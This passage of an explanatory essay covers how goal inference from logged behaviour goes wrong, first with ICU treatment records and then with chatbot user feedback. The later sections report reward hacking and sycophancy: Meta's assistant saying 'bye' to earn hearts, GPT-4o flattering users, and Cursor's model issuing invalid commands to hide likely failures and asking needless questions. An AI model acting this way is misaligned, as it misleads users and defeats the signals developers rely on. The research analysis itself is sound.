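| All, as recorded | 100% | 70% | 0.85 (inferred) |

The preference here is $\beta$ times the difference in value between treating and not treating. Under the softmax choice model, it equals the logarithm of the odds of treatment, so for patients who want treatment it is $\ln(0.98/0.02)\approx3.9$. A learner without data on wishes has to use the overall odds:

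$$\ln\frac{0.71\times0.98+0.29\times0.02}{0.71\times0.02+0.29\times0.98}\approx\ln\frac{0.70}{0.30}\approx0.85.$$

The learner would conclude that doctors mildly favor treating such patients and fail to do so 30 percent of the time, which misdescribes the doctors' aims for both groups.

A system that maximized the inferred goal would treat everyone, which goes against the wishes of 29 percent of patients, while the doctors went against the wishes of 2 percent. Matching the doctors' overall rate by treating a random 70 percent of patients would be even worse, going against the wishes of 42 percent.

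These doctors follow softmax exactly once we know what each patient wants, so the choice model isn't causing the error. Support is also good, because doctors often treated and often didn't. Data from a million more patients would still give an estimate of 0.85. Testing the model on new patients from the same hospital wouldn't reveal the error either, because it would correctly predict that doctors treat 70 percent of them.

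An estimate of survival might be unbiased even if the log omits patients' wishes. If those wishes are unrelated to prognosis, they vary the treatment much as a coin toss would, and comparing treated with untreated patients gives the right answer. In practice, patients who decline treatment are probably sicker on average, but a log can in principle meet every assumption of off-policy evaluation and still mislead a learner about goals.

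*Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case, in which doctors choose between two treatments according to the patient's blood pressure, but the dataset omits blood pressure. Standard inverse reinforcement learning might infer that one treatment is better and that a quarter of the doctors choose badly. The same data are also consistent with the doctors choosing well based on the missing blood pressure readings. Which explanation to prefer depends on whether one has more confidence in the completeness of the records or in the doctors' judgment.

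### Errors that average out and errors that don't

Some omissions from the logs don't matter across thousands of decisions. If doctors occasionally choose the wrong action for reasons unrelated to the patient, a softmax model treats those choices as noise. In the example, a learner given the patients' wishes would infer the correct 3.9 even though the doctors slip 2 percent of the time.

Averaging fails when the missing fact changes which action is right. The learner averages the doctors' *decisions* and then converts the result into a preference, so it doesn't recover their average preference either. In the example, the inferred preference is 0.85, while the average preference is $0.71\times3.9-0.29\times3.9\approx1.6$.

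People can also make systematic errors. *Identifying Differential Patient Care Through Inverse Intent Inference* (Jeong, Nayak and colleagues, 2024) cites evidence that severely ill women are less likely than men to receive advanced life support such as mechanical ventilation. If bias explains the difference, a learner that assumes doctors act on their goals will wrongly infer that doctors value ventilating women less, and more records will strengthen that inference.

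Jeong and colleagues propose a safer use for such models. They would train a model on the care of one group of patients, apply it to a second group, and compare its choices with the care that group received. This would show where care differs without treating the difference as a goal. It wouldn't show whether bias or an unrecorded reason caused the difference.

### Learning how people err

A learner could consider several choice models, rather than assume one, and infer from the data how people err. Steinhardt and Evans give an example where this helps a great deal. Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task and leaves it until the last day. A learner that assumes she plans perfectly, apart from random noise, is very confident after six days that she doesn't care about the task, because someone who cared would have done it on the first day. A learner that allows for the possibility that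 Alice gives too much weight to immediate unpleasantness never becomes confident that she doesn't care.

This worked because the researchers had thought of procrastination. They mention someone who keeps forgetting and resetting passwords. A learner might infer that this person enjoys resetting them. People forget some strings of characters and not others, which is hard to model. Skalse and Abate point out that the relationship between what people want and what they do is much more complex than any choice model in common use.

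Adding possible biases to the learner's model doesn't help if the real explanation is a fact missing from the log. In the treatment example, a learner could explain the 30 percent of patients who went untreated by a bias toward doing nothing. That would fit the log perfectly, and a system that corrected for the supposed bias would treat everyone.

Even knowing what someone would do in every possible situation may not be enough to infer their goals. Steinhardt and Evans describe Bob, a smoker who would keep smoking even if a fully effective treatment for the habit existed. The theory that Bob values smoking predicts his behavior well in many circumstances, but people reject it because they know something about addiction. A learner could acquire some of that knowledge from tasks with a known goal, but that evidence would come from outside the log.

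### Varied doctors and repeated decisions

The best objection is that a log covering many people and places can show that an inferred goal is wrong. Suppose a second hospital has similar patients, but only 10 percent of them want treatment. Its doctors, who also follow their patients' wishes, treat 12 percent. No single preference can explain treatment rates of both 70 percent and 12 percent, so data from both hospitals could reveal that the learner's model was wrong.

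When a reward function inferred from one hospital's records fails to predict treatment decisions at a second hospital, the failure alone isn't enough to identify the cause. The patients at the second hospital may have different wishes, the doctors may have different goals, or there may be too few beds. Some methods explain varied behavior by assigning different rewards to different groups of decision-makers. If the patients' wishes are what differ, such a method would attribute those wishes to the doctors.

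Repeated decisions about the same patient provide more information. Suppose doctors decide twice whether to treat each patient, and the patient's wishes stay the same. A learner that treats the two decisions as independent predicts that 42 percent of patients will get treatment exactly once, but in the log only 4 percent do, a mismatch that anyone comparing the two figures would notice. With three or more decisions per patient, a learner could sort the patients into two groups and recover the preferences of 3.9 and −3.9 without any record of their wishes.

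So the fourth premise is too strong as stated. More data from the same log can show that a model is incomplete, but can't distinguish between explanations that predict the same decisions. The two groups could reflect patients' wishes, which a system should respect, or a habit of continuing whatever the previous shift did, which it should ignore. They could also reflect an unrecorded medical reason.

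Benac and colleagues turned this idea into a method for estimating how much information might be missing. They fit one reward for all stays, then keep it fixed and look for the smallest separate adjustments to it for each stay that would make the decisions look nearly optimal. In simulated navigation tasks, the average adjustment was 1.2 and 1.1 when one hidden fact influenced the choices, and 2.7 when two did.

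They also applied the method to hourly decisions about intensive care patients with low blood pressure. When the learner was given all 14 recorded clinical variables, a single reward matched 63 percent of the clinicians' decisions, and the adjustments raised this to 89 percent. The average adjustment was 5.6, compared with 13.7 when the learner was given only the elapsed time.

The 89 percent is weak evidence that hidden reasons exist, because the method fits each adjustment to the decisions made during that same stay and reached about 90 percent even when the learner's only input was the time. The size of the adjustments is more informative, but only if clinicians act nearly optimally. If they are inconsistent, the method will count their inconsistency as missing information. Benac and colleagues state this assumption explicitly and suggest treating a large result as a reason to collect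 better data or to be cautious about further analyses.

Testing on held-out data can even favor the wrong goal. In another example from Steinhardt and Evans, someone does a boring task for 99 days to achieve something important on day 100. A model that assumes the person simply enjoys boring tasks is right 99 percent of the time. A model that is right about the goal but slightly wrong about the plan may be less accurate, so a researcher who chose by accuracy would pick the wrong model. The mistake would matter if a shortcut to the goal appeared, because the person would take it and the model would predict more boring work.

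Hospital records are prone to this because they are short. A doctor may limit fluids now to make recovery easier weeks later, but a 72-hour record ends before that recovery. Steinhardt and Evans suggest concentrating on the few predictions most closely tied to the goal. This seems sensible but requires some idea of what the goal might be.

### Goal inference without outcomes

Many of the clinical failures came from estimating how treatment affects survival. A learner that infers goals may still be prone to those failures, even though it doesn't need to know who survived.

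Inferring goals from logged behavior avoids some of the clinical failures. But to infer from a dose what a doctor wanted, the learner needs an estimate of what the doctor expected the dose to do, and this often comes from the same log. In the earlier example of 200 patients, unrecorded severity made a helpful treatment seem to raise mortality by 21 percentage points. The doctors treated exactly half of the patients, so a learner would infer that they valued treating and not treating equally. If it also took the confounded difference in mortality as the effect of treatment, it would falsely infer that the doctors either don't care about survival or value giving the treatment for its own sake as much as 21 percentage points of survival.

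Researchers could ask doctors what they expected instead of estimating it. They could also use outcomes as a check, as Rambachan did to identify judges who made systematic mistakes. A method that needs no outcome data is easier to apply, but researchers without outcome data can't run that check.

### How researchers checked the goals they inferred

Several teams have inferred clinicians' goals from intensive-care records. The simplest check is whether the inferred goal predicts doctors' decisions. Lee, Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez (2019), in *Truly Batch Apprenticeship Learning with Deep Successor Features*, used it to study what doctors aim for when they give vasopressors. They had records of 17,898 sepsis patients from the Boston database, with 46 variables and five dose levels. Their method builds on the apprenticeship learning of Abbeel and Ng. It looks for a reward under which the doctors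 do better than every other policy tried so far. The reward is a weighted sum of features $\phi(s,a)$, so a policy's value depends only on its expected total of each feature:

$$\mu^\pi=\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t\gamma^t\phi(s_t,a_t)\right].$$

Estimating this total for an untried policy is also off-policy evaluation, with features in place of rewards. It had the same problem of support, because very few records could show where a policy would lead if it differed greatly from what doctors did. On the sepsis data, the method converged only when it started from a policy that already imitated the doctors.

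The policy that was best under the inferred reward chose the same dose level as the doctors 79 percent of the time on held-out patients. The imitation program it started from did so 80 percent of the time, and random choice 20 percent. Always predicting "no vasopressor" would be a harder baseline to beat than random choice. In the AI Clinician's second database, patients were on vasopressors only 17 percent of the time. If the share was similar here, that constant prediction would have matched the doctors about 83 percent of the time.

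Clinical experts also judged the inferred reward sensible. It favored a high vasopressor dose when blood pressure or platelet count was low, or when heart rate was high. But a reward for giving a drug in certain states can simply reflect when doctors give it. Vasopressors don't treat a low platelet count, which probably just marks the sickest patients. A system with this reward as its goal might give vasopressors to someone whose platelet count was low for another reason.

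Other studies checked whether patients would do better under a policy trained on the inferred reward. In *Towards more efficient and robust evaluation of sepsis treatment*, Yu and Huang (2023) used records of 14,012 patients. With a small decision tree, they identified blood oxygen level and clotting time as the most important measurements for mortality. They then used inverse reinforcement learning to set the reward's weights for these two measurements and for standard indicators such as blood pressure and lactate. The best of seven such rewards led to a policy with an estimated mortality of 11.3 percent, compared with 14.5 percent for the clinicians.

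The 11.3 percent comes from converting a doubly robust estimate into mortality, using a curve fitted to the same database. It has the usual weaknesses of off-policy estimates, and it doesn't test whether doctors have the inferred goal. The learned policies generally used about 40 percent less fluid and 35 percent less vasopressor than the clinicians did, which is evidence that doctors don't have that goal. If doctors come close to maximizing the inferred reward, the best policy for that reward should resemble theirs. If they don't, the method had little basis for inferring the reward from their behavior. The learned policies might still be better, but then the reward is a proposal for what doctors *should* pursue.

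In *Offline Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe-Critical Decision Making in Healthcare*, Fang, Liu and Gong (2024) inferred what doctors avoid, such as dangerously high doses. They noticed that doctors gave different vasopressor doses to patients in the same recorded state and attributed this to the patients' histories, so their model uses each patient's whole recorded history. This can recover the reason for a dose if earlier measurements reveal it, but not if nobody recorded it.

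The test of the resulting policy ranks equal numbers of survivors and non-survivors by how close the doctor's dose was to the recommended one, then counts the survivors in the closest half. A policy of never giving vasopressors would probably do well on this test, because survivors tend to have received less of these drugs. Mortality plots for the AI Clinician had the same problem.

A third kind of check compares doctors with each other. In *Pruning the Path to Optimal Care*, Bovenzi, Carmel and colleagues (2024) studied 4,488 patients with low blood pressure and 6,224 with sepsis. They inferred a reward from all the stays, scored each stay by how far its decisions fell short of the best ones under that reward, removed the worst-scoring half of the stays, and inferred the reward again. They treat the removed decisions as mistakes because these depart from the consensus.

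In the treatment example, with one decision per patient, this procedure would make the inference much worse. The 30 percent of patients who went untreated because doctors respected their refusal would have the lowest scores, so the procedure would remove them all. Everyone left would have received treatment, and the second round would infer an overwhelming preference for treating.

Bovenzi and colleagues acknowledge that doctors may not have a clear consensus and that a poor first model could remove relevant cases. They also report that removal was unrelated to death in hospital ($p=0.29$ for low blood pressure and $0.51$ for sepsis). Death is a crude measure, so the removed decisions may still have been worse, but this result is not evidence that they were.

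Some of the inferred rewards are also hard to believe as goals. After the removal, the 25 most highly rewarded sepsis states had an average oxygen fraction of 1.00, or pure oxygen, which doctors normally reserve for severe breathing failure. The lowest-rewarded states averaged 0.94, so these high values may reflect how the team filled in missing data. The study also found that Black patients would gain more than White patients from consensus treatment. The introduction reports this for sepsis patients, but the results and discussion report it for patients with low blood pressure. The gain is measured in the inferred reward, so it means little unless that reward is right.

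Clinicians' written judgments come closest to independent evidence. *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* used discharge summaries from 25,370 intensive-care stays. A language model scored each patient's course from 1 to 5, and the team then fitted a reward to give higher totals to stays with higher scores. Three clinicians also scored 150 of the summaries. Their agreement with the language model was 0.91 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and with each other it was 0.92. The team also shuffled the scores among patients and learned a reward from the shuffled scores. That reward had almost no correlation with patients' outcomes, so the real scores contained information.

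The closer doctors' doses were to the learned policy's, the more days patients spent without organ support. The association with mortality was about as strong as for a policy trained on survival alone. The pattern held, though more weakly, in 4,404 patients from Amsterdam. These are associations, as the paper says, and patients who needed little treatment may account for much of them.

Unlike vital signs and doses, discharge summaries can include what the patient wanted. But under the language model's instructions, a move to hospice or a plan not to escalate treatment strongly favors a score of 3, which means survival with a poor outcome. A patient who chose comfort care and received it would therefore usually score no higher than one left permanently dependent on a ventilator, even if the summary recorded that choice. The three clinicians used the same scoring scheme, so their agreement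 with the language model shows only that it applied the scheme as they would, not that the scheme reflects what patients want.

Clinicians' rejections of a program's advice are another possible source of evidence. *Learning from Disagreement* (2026) criticizes treating departures from a learned policy as clinicians' errors, and proposes using their overrides to correct the program. An override is more informative than an ordinary decision because the clinician has considered a specific alternative and refused it. The paper aims to make overrides rarer by improving the recommendations. But they could also become rarer because clinicians get tired of overriding the program, so it would help to record the reason for each override.

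### Imitation when the record is incomplete

A system that only has to do as well as the doctors may not need to know their goals. *Causal imitation learning* asks when a program can match people's results even though the log omits something they knew. Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, answer this with a causal diagram, in which arrows show what influences what. Let $X$ be the action, $Y$ the result that matters and $Z$ a set of recorded variables available to the program. Copying how often people take each action, given $Z$, produces the same results as theirs if

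$$Y\perp X\mid Z\quad\text{in the diagram without the arrows that leave }X.$$

Removing those arrows takes away the action's own effect, so the condition requires that nothing else links the action to the result among cases with the same $Z$.

The treatment example fails this condition because a patient's wishes influence both whether doctors treat and whether treatment is a good result for that patient, and nothing in the log accounts for this link. Without data on wishes, a program can do what at most 71 percent of patients want, compared with 98 percent for the doctors.

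Suppose doctors write an order about life support after talking to each patient, and the whole team then acts only on that order. If the order is in the log, it can serve as $Z$. A program that copies what doctors do for each kind of order will respect patients' wishes as well as the doctors do, even though nobody recorded those wishes. A hospital can therefore use the analysis to work out which missing facts it needs to record and which it can safely leave out.

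*Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Kumor, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2022) extends the approach to sequences of decisions. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska, 2025) separates facts that the expert knew from disturbances that neither the expert nor the program could observe. Its method uses earlier parts of each trajectory to correct for the disturbances, which works only if those parts are unrelated to the current disturbance. The method beat existing ones on simulated control tasks. A patient's history can also provide clues about what the doctors knew, as in the example with repeated decisions.

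These methods are only a partial remedy. Someone has to draw the causal diagram, and no one can fully confirm from the log that it is right. Matching the doctors' results also doesn't reveal what they wanted, so it gives little guidance on what to do in situations they never faced.

### Which clinical failures transfer

Unrecorded reasons for decisions also cause errors in goal inference, and in more cases than in off-policy evaluation. A missing fact biases off-policy evaluation when it influences both the decision and the outcome, but it can mislead goal inference just by changing what the decision-maker is trying to do. Misdated decisions cause errors in goal inference too. If averaging hides the drop in blood pressure that prompted a vasopressor, a learner may infer that doctors like to give the drug to patients with normal blood pressure.

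Lack of support is also a problem for inferring goals, because people's choices provide little evidence about situations they always avoid. A log is therefore least informative about the situations in which a system would go beyond the recorded behavior.

Reward misspecification takes a different form when the reward is inferred from behavior. Researchers no longer write the reward, but they still select the model of how people make choices and the features from which the learner can build a reward. If all the features are vital signs, laboratory values and doses, the learner cannot infer a reward for respecting a patient's refusal of treatment, however much data it has.

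Errors in the estimated behavior policy also take a different form, and they often do less damage. If doctors choose an action 2 percent of the time and a researcher estimates 1 percent, the importance weight for that action doubles. The inferred preference against it rises only from 3.9 to 4.6, because it depends on the logarithm of the odds. The exception is an action that never occurs in the log, for which the data put no upper limit on how strongly people might dislike it.

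The collapse in effective sample size mostly doesn't carry over to inferring goals. Fitting a choice model uses every recorded decision, so a policy of never treating can't rank best just because healthy patients get most of the weight. These problems return only if researchers then estimate how well a policy trained on the inferred reward would perform.

Each decision is itself evidence about goals, so sparse outcomes aren't a direct problem either. In the treatment example, 400 decisions would be enough to estimate the preference to within about 0.2. Without data on patients' wishes, though, the estimate would settle on 0.85 just as quickly.

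## User logs as training signals for language models

Companies that run AI chatbots also learn from logged human behavior. Their logs contain what users asked, how the system replied and what users did next, such as clicking, rating the reply, writing again or leaving. In these logs, developers can fix several of the defects found in hospital records, so the logs are a good test of the argument about inferred goals. If a system still learns the wrong goal from them, poor record-keeping can't be the whole explanation.

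### From a reaction to a training objective

Developers usually start by fitting a *reward model*, a second program that predicts how people would judge a response. They then adjust the chatbot so that its responses get higher predicted scores.

The standard data for the first stage are comparisons, in which a person sees two responses to a prompt $x$ and picks the better one. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes the widely used Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that

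$$P(y_1\text{ preferred to }y_2)=\frac{1}{1+\exp\left(-[r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)]\right)}.$$

Training finds the reward $r$ that makes the recorded choices most likely under the softmax choice model with two options, so it relies on the same assumption about mistakes.

Most users see only one response and occasionally press a feedback button. Developers use this feedback to train a classifier that predicts the probability of a signal, such as a thumbs-up, from the conversation and the response.

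In the second stage, the developers combine one or more rewards $r_k$ with weights $w_k$. In simplified form, they look for the chatbot policy $\pi$ that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[\sum_k w_k\,r_k(x,y)\Big]-\lambda\,D(\pi,\pi_0),$$

where $\pi_0$ is the chatbot before this training and $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two. The second term keeps the chatbot close to its earlier behavior, much as some treatment policies have to stay close to doctors' practice. A simpler method is to keep only the highest-scoring of $N$ responses. A larger $N$ selects more strongly for whatever the reward model likes, including its mistakes.

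### What developers can do that hospitals can't

| | Hospital records | Chatbot logs |
|---|---|---|
| Untried actions | Doctors may never try them | Developers can try them on some users |
| Probability of each action | Researchers estimate it | The model computes it |
| Comparing two policies | Needs a clinical trial | Needs a routine live test |
| Reasons for a decision | Often missing | Often missing, but developers can ask |
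| Outcome | Usually known for every patient | Rarely known |
| Who gives feedback | Doesn't matter for survival | A small, self-selected group |

A chatbot samples its response from probabilities that it has just calculated, so developers who store those probabilities know the behavior policy exactly. The importance weights can still be extreme, because a response consists of many small choices. If a new version is 5 percent more likely to pick each of 200 word fragments, the weight for the whole response is about 17,000. But developers can usually avoid these weights by running an A/B test, in which they assign users at random to the old or new version and compare what happens.

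Developers can also keep collecting data that match the current version. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe 15 versions of a Meta model for chatting with AI characters. They trained two copies of one version, one using prompts from the latest version's conversations and the other using prompts from earlier versions' conversations. In a live test, use per active user was 10.6 percent higher for the copy trained with the recent prompts.

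Outside researchers don't have these advantages. In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026), Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues used public conversations with older OpenAI models. The response probabilities are not available for these models, so the researchers accepted a biased training objective.

Hospital records are better than chat logs in one respect, because they show which patients died. A chat log usually ends when the user leaves, so it doesn't show whether the advice turned out to be good. Shopping is a partial exception. *Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents* (2026) uses purchases as outcomes, but purchases, like survival, are sparse and delayed, and they don't show whether the buyer was happy with them later.

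### Meta's heart reactions

Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained Meta's assistant to earn heart emojis, which users gave to about 0.1 percent of its messages. They chose hearts partly because users who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be active in the second week. A 10-point higher share of hearts was associated with 8 percent higher odds of being active. This is a correlation, and people who already like the assistant may both give more hearts and keep using it.

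The reward model was trained on a million examples, a tenth of which had hearts from users. It treated every message without a heart as a negative example, even though most users never react to anything. It still predicted behavior well. Across 10 versions of the assistant not trained to earn hearts, the average predicted score correlated at 0.95 with the change in how often users gave hearts.

Han and colleagues then trained three versions with the same weights on helpfulness (0.7) and safety (0.3) but different weights on hearts. They tested each version on at least a million live prompts.

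| Weight on hearts | Heart rate | Messages with "bye" | Helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | 0.72% | baseline |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 2.0% | −4% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 2.8% | −16% |

The 28 percent gain means about 1,280 hearts per million messages instead of 1,000. The 9.7 percent gain is less certain ($p=0.034$) because the calculation treats prompts as independent, although one user can send many.

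The goodbyes are an example of *reward hacking*, in which a system raises its reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. Users often give a heart as they end a pleasant conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The version with the highest weight on hearts sometimes said goodbye turn after turn to a user typing gibberish. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions. Saying goodbye earlier doesn't satisfy users, because a goodbye was a sign that they were already satisfied, just as light treatment in sepsis records was a sign that a patient wasn't very ill.

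But the goodbyes explain little of the gain. If goodbyes were still twice as likely to get a heart, the extra goodbyes would account for only about 2 of the 28 percentage points. Han and colleagues think the main change was a more cheerful tone, and the largest gains came in role-play, relationship support and companionship. It is much harder to judge whether that tone is an improvement than whether the assistant should say "bye" to someone who has just arrived. Their reward model was poor at distinguishing factual from non-factual responses and sometimes penalized justified refusals.

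### The April 2025 ChatGPT update

OpenAI had a more serious failure with an update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT. The company started releasing the update on April 24, 2025, and began fully withdrawing it four days later. The model had become *sycophantic*, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions.

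The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also says that user feedback can favor agreeable responses and probably amplified the problem. But the update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment. OpenAI reports no test of the same update without the thumbs reward, so we can't tell how much the ratings contributed.

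OpenAI's offline evaluations of the update generally looked good before release, and the users in a small A/B test seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but none of the evaluations measured sycophancy specifically. OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called that the wrong decision.

The A/B test may well have been accurate, since it didn't depend on an estimated behavior policy or a handful of matching records, and users probably did like the model. But it didn't show whether they would still approve after acting on the advice. In its April 29 statement, reproduced in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed the sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback.

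Users disagreed about sycophancy. In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), users expressed positive feelings about it in about 10 percent of the discussions analyzed. One person defended it from the standpoint of a mental health professional, while another blamed it for false confidence in a project. The discussions include only people who chose to post, so the 10 percent may not hold for users in general.

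### Who reacts, and when

Randomly assigning users to versions doesn't make the users who react representative of everyone. Suppose a company gives a flattering version to 100,000 users and a frank version to another 100,000. On reflection, 70 percent of users would prefer the frank version. Those users give a heart to 1 in 1,000 replies they like, while the other 30 percent give one to 4 in 1,000, and nobody gives a heart to the version they like less. The frank version gets about 70 hearts and the flattering version about 120. Adding more users would make the company more confident in the wrong conclusion that most users prefer the flattering version.

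The timing of feedback also matters. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied conversations with Anthropic's Claude that could lead people to believe false things, or to judge and act against their own values. Severe cases were rare, and even the most common kind occurred in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. In a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with moderate or severe potential for any of these harms got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average.

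The ratings were different when the conversation contained evidence that harm had occurred. Some users had sent messages written by Claude to people close to them and regretted it at once. Conversations showing that people had acted or judged against their own values had much lower ratings than average. But conversations showing that users had adopted false beliefs still had above-average ratings, probably because most of those users hadn't noticed. A thumbs-down can therefore record harm that users regret quickly, but not harm they regret a month later or never.

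This doesn't prove that users preferred the harmful parts, because each rating covered a whole conversation and nobody rated an alternative response. Sharma and colleagues also point out that some people may want to defer to an assistant. Judging whether that is a mistake requires knowing the person's values and what happened next, and a single conversation usually contains neither.

### Engagement and considered preference

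Even an exact measurement of how a change affects users' behavior can fail to identify what they want. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) shows this with a model of someone scrolling through posts or videos. The modeled platform aims only to make users happy, so the problem doesn't depend on a conflict between their happiness and profit.

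They divide the user into an impulsive part and a reflective part. After each item, the reflective part wants to continue with probability $q$. Each item appeals to the impulsive part with probability $p$, and then the user automatically goes on to the next one, whatever the reflective part wants. Let $v$ be the average value of an item while the reflective part is still interested, and $W$ the value of spending that time elsewhere. If the user visits at all, the expected session length $T$ and the expected benefit $S$ are

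$$\mathbb{E}[T]=\frac{1}{1-q}+\frac{p}{1-p},\qquad \mathbb{E}[S]=\frac{v-W}{1-q}-\frac{pW}{1-p}.$$

The first term in each formula covers the time the user wants to spend. The second covers the time after that, when the user stays only because the items are hard to resist.

Suppose $v=4$, $W=1$ and both probabilities are 0.5. The platform then tries two changes:

| | $q$ | $p$ | Session length | Benefit to user |
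|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3 | 5 |
| More lasting interest | 0.8 | 0.5 | 6 | 14 |
| Harder to resist | 0.5 | 0.8 | 6 | 2 |

Both changes double the average session length. The whole distribution of session lengths is the same for both, because swapping $p$ and $q$ doesn't affect it. An A/B test with unlimited users would measure the effect perfectly but wouldn't show which change had helped people. If the platform kept raising $p$, sessions would get longer until $p$ reached 6/7. The benefit would then be zero, and any further increase would make the user stop visiting.

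The platform's error is in its choice model, which assumes that people stay only because they want to. The usual clinical explanations don't apply, because the log has no missing actions, no unrecorded patients and no error in the estimated effect. Kleinberg and colleagues correct the model by assuming that only the reflective part's preferences count. Most of us would probably accept that for late-night scrolling, but it is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, and we can't confirm it from session lengths.

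Other evidence can help distinguish the two cases. A platform could ask people how long they had wanted to stay, or check whether fewer people visit as sessions get longer. It could also insert a break, and if many users leave then, the items were probably keeping them longer than they wanted. Kleinberg and colleagues note that interpreting such a design change requires some prior idea of how it affects people. Their model shows that longer sessions can make users worse off, but it doesn't estimate how often this happens.

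### Learning from what users write next

A follow-up message can contain a reason, which a heart can't. Kleine Buening and colleagues use this in a method that needs no separate reward model. Let $y$ be a response to the conversation $x$, and $o$ the user's next message. They show the chatbot that later message and calculate how much it changes the probability of each word fragment $y_i$ in the original response:

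$$A_i=\log\frac{\pi(y_i\mid x,o,y_{<i})}{\pi(y_i\mid x,y_{<i})},$$

where $y_{<i}$ is the part of the response before that fragment. Training makes fragments with a positive $A_i$ more likely and those with a negative $A_i$ less likely. For example, a user asks for only "yes" or "no", gets a full sentence and complains. The complaint lowers the probability of the extra words, so the chatbot learns to leave them out. If the next message is about something else, the values stay close to zero and little changes.

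Researchers trained small open models on about 14,000 real conversations selected for containing feedback. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model improved from 49.3 to 51.9 on AlpacaEval, a test of response quality, and from 83.9 to 85.0 on a test of following instructions. With randomly chosen conversations, the gains were smaller, and the model's score on hard mathematics and coding prompts fell from 14.0 to 13.4. These results show that ordinary conversations contain useful corrections, but not that users were better off.

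Kleine Buening and colleagues also prove that their method maximizes the user's hidden reward under idealized assumptions about how users respond. Real users can correct only the errors they notice, and they may reply enthusiastically when a response confirms a false belief. The paper warns that follow-ups may reward misleading or unsafe responses, and that the method can't by itself distinguish good feedback from bad.

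Some newer methods use stricter criteria for what counts as a judgment. *Learning through Discernment* (2026) uses a language model to check whether a reaction is a clear verdict on the result before scoring it. Silence, sarcasm, settling for less and thanks for the effort don't count. This seems much better than treating silence as disapproval, but the system then learns from an even more selective group of users. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) combines a user's follow-ups with their long-term conversation history, which may supply some of the missing context.

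### How well developers' safeguards work

One safeguard is to mix user reactions with other rewards. With a low weight on hearts, Han and colleagues got a smaller gain, a small loss of helpfulness and no obvious repetition of goodbyes. This is reasonable evidence that a low weight limits the damage. But OpenAI was also mixing signals when the balance between them shifted, and nobody knew the right weights in advance. Han and colleagues suggest optimizing for hearts only among responses that already score highly on helpfulness. That might prevent the pointless goodbyes, but the method would still depend on how well the helpfulness score detects flattery.

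Carefully collected preferences may be safer than raw ratings. Sharma and colleagues tested a standard Anthropic preference model, trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless responses, on 360 artificial prompts designed to get a chatbot to take over users' judgments. Choosing the highest-scoring of up to 32 responses didn't change the rate of this behavior much. The preference model therefore didn't show the strong bias that the thumbs ratings would suggest, but it also did little to reduce the behavior.

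Offline checks have a mixed record. Han and colleagues' correlation of 0.95 comes from versions that hadn't been trained on hearts, and a reward model can become less reliable once a chatbot has learned to score well on it. For example, a reward model based on user conversations rated the responses of version 12 of Meta's character model higher 70.7 percent of the time, but use per active user fell by 2.9 percent in the live test. A second reward model, based on internal conversations, rated the new version's responses higher only 43.7 percent of the time.

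Nie and colleagues now treat such disagreement as a warning and try to keep the preference rate below 65 percent. The next three versions stayed within that limit and improved engagement again. That is encouraging, but it's only three versions, and the team also changed other things, such as its instructions to annotators. The check protects engagement, the team's stated goal, but it can't show whether people wanted to spend more time talking to AI characters.

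Another reply is that live users expose cheating. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how the company Cursor updates its coding model from users' responses as often as every five hours. One measure is the share of the model's edits that stay in users' code, which is closer to a real outcome than a heart reaction is. In an A/B test, this share rose by 2.28 percent, and dissatisfied follow-ups fell by 3.13 percent.

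The training still produced two exploits. Cursor had discarded examples in which the model issued an invalid command, so the model learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it would probably fail, which kept those failures out of the training data. (The AI Clinician's developers also excluded some patients partly because of their outcomes, but their program couldn't influence who was excluded.) Later, the model began asking unnecessary questions to put off risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Cursor corrected the reward in both cases.

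Jackson and colleagues argue that each exploit works like a bug report, and that a higher reward means a better model if the reward captures what users want. This is convincing for failures that frustrate people trying to get working code, but much less so for flattery, because the users who should report it may be giving it a thumbs-up. Even at Cursor, the company discovered the unnecessary questions through its own monitoring.

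After the ChatGPT update, OpenAI promised to let concerns about a model's behavior block a release even when A/B tests look good. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* also says the company will give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. It could measure this by keeping randomly chosen groups of users on each version for several months, then asking which advice they had followed and whether they were glad they had. It would need replies from most of them, including those who had stopped using ChatGPT. Even then, people who still believed something false because of the chatbot would probably say they were satisfied, so someone would have to check the advice itself.
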